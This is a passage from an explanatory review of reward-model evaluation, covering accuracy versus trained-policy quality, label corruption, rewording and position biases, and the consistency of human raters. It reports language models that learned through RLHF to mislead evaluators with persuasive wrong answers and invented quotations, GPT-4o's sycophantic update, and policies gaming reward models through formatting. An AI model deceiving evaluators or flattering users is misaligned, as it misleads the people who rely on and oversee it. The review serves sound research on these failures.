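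Other errors make hardly any difference. A wrong score usually does no harm if it is still below the policy's starting average, unless the answer was in fact the best one. An error on an answer that the policy almost never gives also has little effect, if training does not go on too long. Shang and colleagues used these distinctions to design accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful errors. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures usually predicted the quality of the trained policy better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes weak.

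For framing effects, this suggests that which answers a wording favours matters more than how many labels it changes. A wording that makes raters overrate hedged answers would probably do most harm to a policy that already hedges often. A benchmark built from other models' answers might contain few such answers and so barely reveal the problem.

### Judges that explain their verdicts

Many recent reward models are generative, meaning that they write out a judgement instead of producing a single number. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two of them, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, in *R-Align*. Their pairwise accuracies were, respectively, 74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3, 88.5% and 87.9% on pairs from RewardBench 2, and 65.1% and 65.2% on PPE's human preferences. Lai and colleagues then trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each judge under the same conditions. The reward rose steadily in both runs,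 but on tests of science, coding, instruction following and general ability, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

Lai and colleagues blame correct verdicts reached for the wrong reasons. In their example, a user has frozen during a presentation, and the judge rightly prefers the sympathetic answer but cites its bullet points as the reason. A policy trained by this judge might learn to write bullet points rather than to be sympathetic. To count such cases, they had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for every pair of answers and then check whether each judge's explanation matched it. The explanation did not match for 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 and 62.4% on PPE, compared with 40.0% and 36.9% for Qwen3-14B.

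The explanation is plausible, but this comparison involves only two judges, and the more successful one comes from the same Qwen3 family as the policy, which might explain some of the difference. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the standard it applied, and its verdicts failed the check only 1.6% to 5.6% of the time. In addition, a judge's written reasons may not be what produced its verdict.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that more accurate judges can train worse policies. They compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer immediately. They trained both kinds to imitate a larger gold judge, which had been trained on Reddit votes on short stories and agreed with 79% of held-out votes. The reasoning judges matched the gold judge more often at every size tested. But when the judges were used to train policies to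 write stories, the answer-only judges produced the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons.

In one comparison, where judge and policy each had four billion parameters, the policy trained by the answer-only judge peaked at 961 Elo points. The policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of the main run. A policy trained by a reasoning judge with no special training scored 542 at the same point, although that judge was only 60.0% accurate in a separate test, compared with 83.2% for the trained version.

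All these ratings come from the gold judge, an answer-only model trained by the same method as the answer-only judges, so it might favour the same kinds of answer. A limited check with a different judge was inconclusive overall. The reasoning judges were also trained by a different method from the others, so Raychev and colleagues don't claim that reasoning itself caused the problem.

### Deliberately corrupted labels

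Developers could rely on validation to catch bad labels if those labels always lowered pairwise accuracy. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random share of Anthropic's HH-RLHF training pairs, leaving the test labels unchanged. Wu measured accuracy and the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers.

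Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the margin for a reward model with 86 million parameters. For a model with two billion parameters, halving the margin required swapping about 33%. Accuracy changed much less. The smaller model's accuracy dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

The Bradley-Terry model explains much of this. If raters prefer A to B with probability p and somebody swaps a random share s of the labels, the data will show a preference for A with probability

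p′ = s + (1 − 2s)p

With p = 0.8 and 20% of labels swapped, p′ is 0.68. The gap between the scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still scores higher. Given enough data, random swaps shrink every gap without reversing any, as long as s is below 50%. At 50%, the labels carry no information.

Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The benefit shrank as corruption increased, and with half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random ones. The corrupted model's own scores for its picks still rose with the number of answers, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress. This would happen with any scorer, because even among random numbers, the highest of 64 tends to be larger than the highest of eight.

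By that point, however, accuracy had fallen by 17.4 points to the level of chance, so ordinary validation would have detected the problem. Wu's results are more worrying for moderate corruption, which barely lowers accuracy. Even there, the reward model trained on the original labels served as the "gold" judge of the picks, rather than a group of people. The experiment therefore measured how far selection departed from that model's scoring, including any biases it had learned from the original raters.

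Random swaps also imitate a framing effect poorly, because framing would push labels in a consistent direction and affect the test labels too. Wu came closer by swapping only the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, where slightly different wording could most easily change a rater's choice. This nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, whereas swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. The overall share of bad labels is therefore a poor guide to the damage they do.

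### When people approve of wrong answers

Going back to people for the final evaluation may not help if the policy has learned to exploit their weaknesses. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this with tasks whose correct answers they knew. In the first, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a computer program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could write and run tests.

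For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on Chatbot Arena votes and another on earlier human judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. A pilot study showed that people checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the original set.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after | Evaluators' overall error rate, before and after |
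|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models hardly became more accurate. In the second case the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They spent as much time as before on the reading task and slightly more on the programs, so they had not become lazier. The trained models' wrong answers had become more persuasive. On the reading task, these answers included invented statistics and quotations that sounded authoritative. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the original tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the original tests,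 but it was easier to read and its mistake was easier to find.

The programming reward would have done well in a comparison with human ratings, because it correlated at 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The full set of tests, which Wen and colleagues used to define correctness, correlated at only 0.49, so anyone choosing between the two measures by their agreement with human judgement would have chosen the worse one. Models that Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself gave more correct answers and misled people far less often.

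Both models had seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Evaluators with more time might also have caught more of the errors, but the people who supply preference data often work quickly too. Wen and colleagues note that much crowdsourced feedback comes from untrained users who spend about a minute on a comparison.

A related failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The following month, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes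 had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It reached this diagnosis after the event, without an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

According to the same account, the update had done well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy, and it decided to launch the update because of the favourable results.

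## How reward models respond to rewording and reordering

Developers can find some faults in a reward model without asking anyone which answer is better. An invariance test changes the presentation of an answer but not its content, and measures how much the model's score or choice changes. Suppose a reward model prefers the answer "Dolphin and shark" to a longer list of sea creatures, but adding a space before every full stop reverses the preference. Whichever answer is better, one of the two comparisons must be wrong.

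The strict version of the test requires the score to stay put:

r(x′, y′) ≈ r(x, y)

where x′ and y′ are the reworded prompt and answer. A looser version changes both answers in a pair in the same way and requires only that the ranking survive. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, prefer the looser version. Putting an answer in quotation marks leaves its meaning alone but arguably makes it uglier, so a slightly lower score might be fair. If both answers gain quotation marks, the better one should still win.

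Neither version of the test needs human labels, but both are valid only if people agree that the change is irrelevant, and sometimes they won't. Few people would think an extra space matters. Spelling mistakes are harder to dismiss, since careful spelling may be part of what makes a job application good. A paraphrase that changes "may cause" to "causes" removes a hedge, so it is appropriate for the reward model's score to change.

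### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, word fragment or symbol that a language model handles as a unit. Models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma have about 256,000.

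In one reward model with three billion parameters, "freedom" scored highest, at 3.36. "LOVE" scored 3.25, "imagination" 2.84 and "love" 2.28, so love ranked above imagination only when written in capitals. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between "LOVE" and "love" would correspond to raters preferring the capitals about 72% of the time.

Replacing "greatest" with "best" made little difference to the scores. Christian and colleagues then changed the prompt to ask for the worst thing ever. Using ratings of each word's emotional tone from existing word lists, they measured how steeply the scores rose or fell with tone, separately for positive and negative words. Scores were more sensitive to differences among positive words than among negative words in eight of the ten models with "greatest" and in nine with "best". With "worst", scores were on average more sensitive to differences among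 negative words, though only five models showed this.

Christian and colleagues compare this with a framing effect in people. People tend to pick the holiday with more striking attractions when asked which of two they would prefer, and the one with more striking drawbacks when asked which to cancel, even if it is the same holiday. But both holiday questions present the same choice, whereas asking for the best thing ever and the worst thing ever calls for different answers, so a reward model should respond differently to the two prompts. "Chair" is a poor answer to both, and a model without any bias would show much the same pattern if it separated "love" from "nice" under one prompt and "genocide" from "drizzle" under the other.

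Christian and colleagues also suggest that the usual practice of asking raters which answer is better, rather than which is worse, might make reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers, where sensitivity matters most for safety training. They did not test this hypothesis by training reward models on labels from raters who had picked the worse answer. A reward model doesn't receive the raters' question, so the wording could affect it only by changing which answers the raters choose. Some of the same models also separated negative words more finely when the prompt called for such words, which suggests that the sensitivity depends at least partly on the prompt.

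Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. The trend was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". But positive words tend to be common, and after Christian and colleagues controlled for emotional tone, the trend was significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The evidence for a preference for common words is therefore good for "worst" but weak for "best". Christian and colleagues suspect that reward models inherit the preference from the language models they are built on, which learn from ordinary text how likely each word is.

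### Rewording benchmark items

Reward models usually score answers much longer than one word. Wu and colleagues tested ten of the leading reward models of the time on full answers, applying 28 kinds of change to items from the original RewardBench. Some changes followed fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on either side of the text. Others imitated everyday noise through typing errors, paraphrases by a language model, or five rounds of translation into Spanish and back.

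The maths items were flawed because every correct answer gave its final result in a box and every wrong answer gave it under the heading "Answer". Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, which does not change whether an answer is right. In one case, accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, so at least 22 of every 100 verdicts changed with the format.

Some changes pushed accuracy well below 50%, the rate expected from random guessing, so the model must have been responding systematically to something the change introduced. The largest drops generally came from deliberately hostile changes. In one of these, Wu and colleagues wrote "bad" in a comment after every line of a correct program and "good" after every line of a faulty one. A programmer might call a misleading comment a real defect, but a program that doesn't work is worse.

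Seven of the ten were conventional reward models, which output a score. Among these, the model that was most accurate on the original items lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes. Accuracy can also hide instability, since it stays the same if rewording turns ten right verdicts wrong and ten wrong verdicts right. Some changes hardly affected accuracy but moved the raw scores a great deal. These shifts can cancel out when both answers are changed in the same way. But a policy in training can change only some of its answers, for example by adding quotation marks, and it will learn to do so if this raises the score.

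Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For an answer y with a human rating s and a paraphrase y′, they minimised

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

The first term keeps the score close to the rating. The second penalises any gap between the answer's score and its paraphrase's score, and α sets the size of the penalty.

| Items | Standard training, original → reworded | Paraphrase penalty, original → reworded |
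|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty reduced the drop in every category, and it helped with many changes that were very different from paraphrases. It also reduced accuracy somewhat on the original items, and the standard model remained more accurate on safety even after rewording. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would have a paraphrase penalty of zero, so stability has to be weighed against accuracy. When Wu and colleagues used each reward model to improve a policy's answers, a language model acting as judge favoured the results of the penalised one in up to 59% of comparisons. The same language model had written the training paraphrases, so the comparison would be worth repeating with human judges.

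### Length and formatting

Testing whether a reward model prefers one style to another requires comparing answers whose styles differ. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses three versions of each right and each wrong answer: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with headings, bullet points and similar formatting. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons. The styles match in three, the right answer is more polished in three, and the wrong answer is more polished in the other three.

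A reward model whose scores depended only on polish would have 100% accuracy when the right answer was more polished, 50% when the styles matched and 0% when the wrong answer was more polished. If style had no effect on the scores, accuracy would be the same in all three conditions.

| Model | Right answer more polished | Same style | Wrong answer more polished | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
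| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

BTRM and SOLAR have almost the same average, but BTRM is biased towards polished answers and SOLAR towards plain ones. These results date from October 2024, and the newer Skywork model that led RewardBench 2 has a much smaller gap.

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a reward model's score changed more when a vague clause was added than when a true statement was made false. The model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct statement that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the statement false but lowered its score by only 0.01. Adding a vague clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false statement then raised the score by 0.19.

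RM-Bench treats an error as something that length and formatting can't make up for, even if they have some value. This is debatable for some of the chat items, where the short correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed wrong ones 406, because a reader might learn more from the longer answer despite its mistake. There is some evidence that RM-Bench scores are related to the results of training. Among four reward models, those that did better on chat items with a more polished wrong answer produced policies with less style bias. Across a wider range of tasks, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench results and policy performance, just short of statistical significance.

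### Position bias in model judges

A language model that compares two answers in one prompt can favour whichever comes first, unlike a reward model that scores one answer at a time. The usual remedy is to ask once in each order and average the results.

Averaging a judge's choices over both orders of a pair can show which answer it prefers but make that preference look much weaker than it is. Let d be the judge's preference for answer A based on content, and b its preference for whichever answer comes first, both measured on the same scale as Bradley-Terry scores. Its overall preference for A is then d + b when A comes first and d − b when A comes second. With d = 1 and no position bias (b = 0), the judge picks A 73% of the time. With d = 1 and b = 3, it picks A 98% of the time when A comes first and 12% when A comes second, which averages to 55%.

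In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that the way earlier studies of moral dilemmas presented the options had confounded their results. Even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's judgements, and they conclude that the earlier findings do not hold. If "(A)" always comes first, swapping the cases cancels a preference for both that label and first place, but it can't show what the model would have answered under other labels.

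Researchers who want to compare models with people may have a reason not to swap the order of the response options. In the main analysis of *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Sonnet received exactly the prompts and response options that human participants had seen. This keeps the comparison like for like, but any position bias stays in the results.

### Yes-or-no questions and inaction

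Wording can also change a finished chatbot's advice. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. The question can be worded as whether to leave the call and help, or as whether to stay on the call rather than help, and answering no to both is inconsistent.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, used reversed questions of this kind to separate two biases. Omission bias, a bias towards inaction, leads to answering "no" to leaving and "yes" to staying, while a bias towards the word "no" leads to answering "no" to both. They found both biases in language models, first with dilemmas like those in earlier research and then with everyday ones adapted from Reddit posts.

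People showed much less yes-or-no bias than the models. According to 404 Media, the difference between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required doing nothing.

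Only the yes-or-no bias is plainly a framing effect, because it is hard to think of a moral view on which the roommate deserves help only if the question contains the word "stay". A preference for inaction may express a moral view, correct or not, since many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find where the biases came from. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the version tuned as a chatbot showed both biases, while the untuned version did not. Neither did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. Tuning for chat therefore probably introduced the biases, although the comparison covers only one family of models and doesn't separate the effect of a reward model from that of other kinds of tuning. Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of a model's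 answers are not enough to detect such problems. A rater who reads the answer to only one wording can't tell that the model would have given the opposite advice under the other.

### Order effects as indifference

An order effect can reflect indifference rather than a mistake. Someone who likes tea and coffee equally may always take whichever the host offers first, and recording no preference would describe that person's tastes correctly. The method in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) fits this interpretation. Mazeika and colleagues had 23 language models choose between pairs drawn from a set of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers into one probability, so a model that always picks the first option gets 50%, the same as if it were indifferent.

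Larger models were more decisive and more consistent across variations of the same comparison. In the largest models, the chance of a cycle in the pooled choices, where a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1%. Coin flips would produce a cycle 25% of the time. A model can therefore have coherent preferences and still be swayed by order when two options are close.

But a pooled figure near 50% may also conceal a real preference, as with the judge whose strong position bias turned 73% into 55%. One way to distinguish this from indifference is to improve one option slightly. Suppose a model always picks whichever of two charities comes first. If it is indifferent between them, an extra £100 for one should make it choose that charity in both orders. If it still picks whichever comes first, position is overriding a preference it ought to have.

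Even when indifference is the right explanation, the order or wording still affects the people who use the model. Pooling two opposite answers may describe the model's values fairly, but someone with a troubled roommate will probably ask only once and receive one definite answer.

### Stable but wrong

A reward model can pass every invariance test and still be wrong. For example, a model that ranked answers by word count would keep nearly all its rankings after extra spaces, quotation marks and spelling mistakes were added to the answers. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make a related point about language models in the title of their paper, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

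Christian and colleagues found a more troubling error when they compared reward models with EloEverything, a website whose visitors rank people, things and concepts. The visitors, who are not a representative sample of humanity, ranked "Black people" about 203rd out of more than 7,000 entries, while the reward models ranked the term 6,591st on average. Ranking it this low under every wording of the question would not make a reward model any better. Christian and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training data, where harmful or rejected answers mention some groups disproportionately often.

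Rewording a reward model's input cannot reveal a framing effect in its training labels, because that effect comes from how developers questioned the raters. If raters marked down bold answers because they were asked which answer to reject, the reward model may give bold answers lower scores however the prompt is phrased. To detect the effect, developers would have to question the raters again in a different way.

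## Whether the same rater gives the same answer twice

Before testing whether a different way of asking changes raters' answers, it helps to know how often their answers change when the same question is repeated. Agreement between raters doesn't measure this. Suppose that for one pair of answers, half the raters firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, while for another pair every rater tosses a coin. Two randomly chosen raters would agree about half the time in both cases. If asked again, all the raters would repeat their choice on the first pair, but about half would change their choice on the second. A reward model given each rater's identity could learn the difference in taste on the first pair, but it could learn nothing from the coin tosses.

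Individual raters can give consistent answers even when they disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters compared pairs of AI-generated answers on a five-point scale. Different raters' scores for meaning correlated at only 0.445. But when the same people saw a pair again after a long delay, with the two answers in reverse order, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average.

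In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters scored how subjective a set of texts was and later scored them again. Their second sets of scores correlated at 0.678 and matched each other better than either matched the same rater's first set. Many of these texts had produced large disagreements the first time, and extreme scores tend to be less extreme on a second try, which may explain part of the change.

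Test-retest checks also miss framing effects if the question is worded the same way each time. Repeating the question reveals a rater's slips because they vary between occasions, but a framing effect stays the same. If the wording always pushes a rater towards cautious answers, that rater will look consistent. So will one who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developers meant something else.

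### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who were asked the same political questions months apart gave answers so loosely related that they were close to random. He inferred that these people had no opinion to report. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes and think people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the distribution of answers shifts dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option. Rating interfaces that don't allow ties force raters who have no preference to give the same kind of answer.

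A constructed preference is different because the person cares about the matter but works out an answer on the spot. The classic evidence is the preference reversal, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971. For example, a woman might be offered a choice between a 90% chance of winning £10 and a 10% chance of winning £90, each worth £9 on average. She chooses the safer bet, but when asked for the lowest price at which she would sell each one, she says £8 for the safer bet and £15 for the long shot. If those prices are what the bets are worth to her, she should have chosen the long shot. One explanation is that people pay more attention to the odds when choosing and to the prize when naming a price.

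No single set of scores for the bets can fit both her choice and her prices. A Bradley-Terry model trained on choices like hers would score the safer bet higher, while a model trained on her prices would score the riskier one higher. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no complete ranking before they are asked, and that they build one from whichever considerations seem relevant at the time.

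People can also be inconsistent when they judge chatbots. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to four language models at once, then rank the models and score each from 0 to 100. The model with the highest score was also ranked first in only 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. People gave both judgements at the end of the same trial, so they had little time to change their minds. But some mismatches must come from near-ties, since someone who likes two models about equally might rank either first.

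General opinions seemed steadier. Two years earlier, the participants had written down how they wanted AI to behave, and 92% agreed that their statement still reflected their preferences. This is a lenient test, because agreeing with one's own words is easier than producing them again. Also, 46.8% of participants chose to edit their statements.

### The same answer with two scores

Kirk and colleagues had recruited these people from the participants in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote prompts and scored the answers on a slider. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for pairs of prompts that came from the same person and had nearly the same meaning. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and found that 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts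 were, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent by the same definition.

The PRISM figure includes many pairs in which the prompts matched but the answers did not, and someone who gives 80 to one answer and 60 to a different one isn't being inconsistent. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical answers, and in 44 of those the answers also came from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, but this seems to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs. PRISM participants scored up to four models' answers to each opening prompt, so if that pool was matched only on prompts, many of its pairs would have different answers.

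The 44 cases with the same prompt, answer and model are the clearest. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hello", answered with a greeting and an offer of help | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A non-committal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
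| Measurement artefact | 4 | An answer that only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

The reasoning behind the first category is that nobody could have a view about a routine greeting that justifies rating it both 10 and 100. In the second category, a reader might see the same answer as balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. This is a sensible way to read the examples, but it classifies the content more than the person. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. They treat this pattern as support for their categories, although generic content was one of the signs they used to recognise a non-attitude. A person who thought the greeting was fine but set the slider wrongly by accident would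 have been put in the same category.

The 44 cases also can't show how often people contradict themselves, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for differing by at least 15 points. Among pairs with identical answers from the same model, the rate of inconsistency could be anywhere from about 7%, if all 547 consistent pairs in the original 683 were of this kind, to 100%, if none were.

It is also unclear how much time passed between the scores. Ghafouri and colleagues say they come from different occasions. But after the opening turn, PRISM participants compared two answers sampled from one model, and *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) notes that a prompt sometimes received identical answers. A participant would then have scored the same text twice in the same turn, which measures how carefully they used the slider more than whether their scores were stable over time. The paper reports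 that the scores one person gave to identical answers fell within a narrow range, attributes the variation to the slider, and suggests treating scores within 5 to 10 points of each other as ties.

### Repeating the whole comparison

Estimating how often raters repeat their answers requires asking them again without first selecting those who changed their minds. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test of this kind. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, with one answer in each pair written with access to personal information about them and the other without. Ten of them returned after three days and judged 75 of the same comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of the 75 (68.0%).

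Some of the other 24 may have changed to "about the same" rather than reversed. If they all reversed, and people were equally consistent on every comparison, a rate of 68% would mean that people gave their usual answer 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This formula also linked agreement between raters to the accuracy ceiling, but here it applies to one person on two occasions. A reward model that always predicted each person's usual answer would then still be wrong a fifth of the time.

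Returning participants repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". Although it would make sense for strong preferences to be steadier, this gap could easily be chance, because the groups contained only 46 and 29 comparisons. The researchers nevertheless used only the "much better" comparisons to train and test their reward model, which reached 72.8% accuracy. The model therefore predicted people's choices about as well as the returning participants' first answers predicted their second.

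A changed answer can also be an improvement. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated chatbot answers during a two-week study and later reconsidered them. Some changed a rating because they had tried the advice, and others because they had checked it against websites or other models. One participant had followed most of a travel itinerary and found it useful for narrowing down options but less dependable on hotel prices. In such cases the later rating is better evidence, and averaging it with the first would discard some of that evidence.

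### Similar requests in different words

PluriHarms participants never rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used their ratings to study sensitivity to wording. The 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the two prompts in three of these pairs should receive the same harm score. For those three pairs, the two ratings differed by no more than 15 points in 70.8% of comparisons and by more than 30 points in 16.7%.

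| Equivalent pair | Average harm score, first prompt | Average harm score, second prompt | Raters who differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Manipulating boron in a nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

In the most extreme case, one person gave one prompt in the reactor pair a score of 100 and the other a score of 0. The first asked for steps to override the boron controls and ignore the alarms, and the second asked for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

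Of the three pairs, only the reactor pair shows a clear shift in one direction. In the app pair, more than a fifth of the raters changed their score by over 30 points, yet the average moved by only 1.1. Either the wording affected people in opposite ways, or many of them would have given a different score to the same wording. A control group that rated one wording twice would help distinguish these explanations. The two Estonian raters changed their scores on rereading, mostly by up to 25 points, even for texts where they had agreed the first time. They were only two people doing a different task, but their results suggest that ordinary variation may well exceed the 15-point threshold for a wording effect.

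The equivalence of the pairs is one researcher's judgement. The two Goldman Sachs prompts are equally harmless, but they are different questions. One is about which degrees are common among senior executives, and the other is about where the chief executive went to college. In the reactor pair, the first prompt is about increasing reactivity rapidly and the second is about maximising power output, which a layperson could take for a legitimate engineering goal.

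In the other four pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues expected one prompt to score higher. For example, they expected a request for a graphic story about children abusing a cat to score above a milder version, but one rater gave the graphic version 6 and the milder one 100. Reversals of more than 15 points made up 7.9% of these comparisons. Many more comparisons, about 106 by the definitions in the paper's appendix, differed by more than 15 points in the expected direction. The headline count of 240 inconsistencies includes these, so nearly half of it consists of ratings that matched the researchers' expectations.

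Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey of 15 participants. Scores shifted by an average of 17.7 points across its two reworded pairs, and one of the shifts was statistically significant. Only about 13% of participants, which would be two people, changed any score by 15 points or more. It is hard to see how so few people could have moved the averages that far, and the sample is too small to add much evidence either way.

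### Removing the inconsistent raters

The most consequential claim in the paper is that inconsistency pushes harm ratings in one direction. To measure it across all of PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of equally many of the rater's scores drawn at random

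A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the rest, and across raters the ratio correlated at −0.65 with the average harm score.

This ratio doesn't involve repeated ratings. A theme can contain both mild and severe prompts, and a careful rater should score them differently. Raters who score near the top of the scale may also look consistent for that reason alone. Suppose two people rate three violent prompts and three harmless ones. The lenient rater gives the violent prompts 40, 60 and 80. The strict rater would score each 40 points higher but can't go above 100, so gives 80, 100 and 100. Both give the harmless prompts 0. Because of the cap, the variance within the violent theme is only 89 for the strict rater, compared with 267 for the lenient one. The expected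 variance of three scores drawn at random from all six is 1,778 for the strict rater and 827 for the lenient one. The ratio is therefore about 0.05 for the strict rater and 0.32 for the lenient one, although neither has contradicted themselves. Dividing by the variance of each rater's own random draws was meant to correct for differences in how people use the scale, but here it widens the gap.

Nobody has checked how much of the correlation this explains. Repeating some prompts would show whether strict raters are steadier. Until then, removing the "inconsistent" half may amount to removing the lenient half, which would raise harm scores even if the lenient raters meant their ratings. The 13.2 points are the difference between the two halves, so dropping one of two equal halves would move the overall average by only about half as much.

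The same doubt applies to the finding that filtering reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues drew panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels from the more consistent half gave a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. A modest difference in strictness is enough to change the verdict on closely divided prompts. The result shows that the choice of raters can decide what a reward model learns to treat as harmful, but not that the excluded raters had no real opinion.

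### Inattention and noise models

A simpler explanation for contradictory scores is that raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies depend on the type of content and persist among raters who pass attention checks and do well on clear-cut items. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the variation in their inconsistency ratio, so developers could not use these traits to screen out bad raters. But a rater can pass every attention check and still be careless with one slider in thirty. Inattention could also explain why the inconsistencies depend on content, since attention is likely to lapse on items such as a routine greeting.

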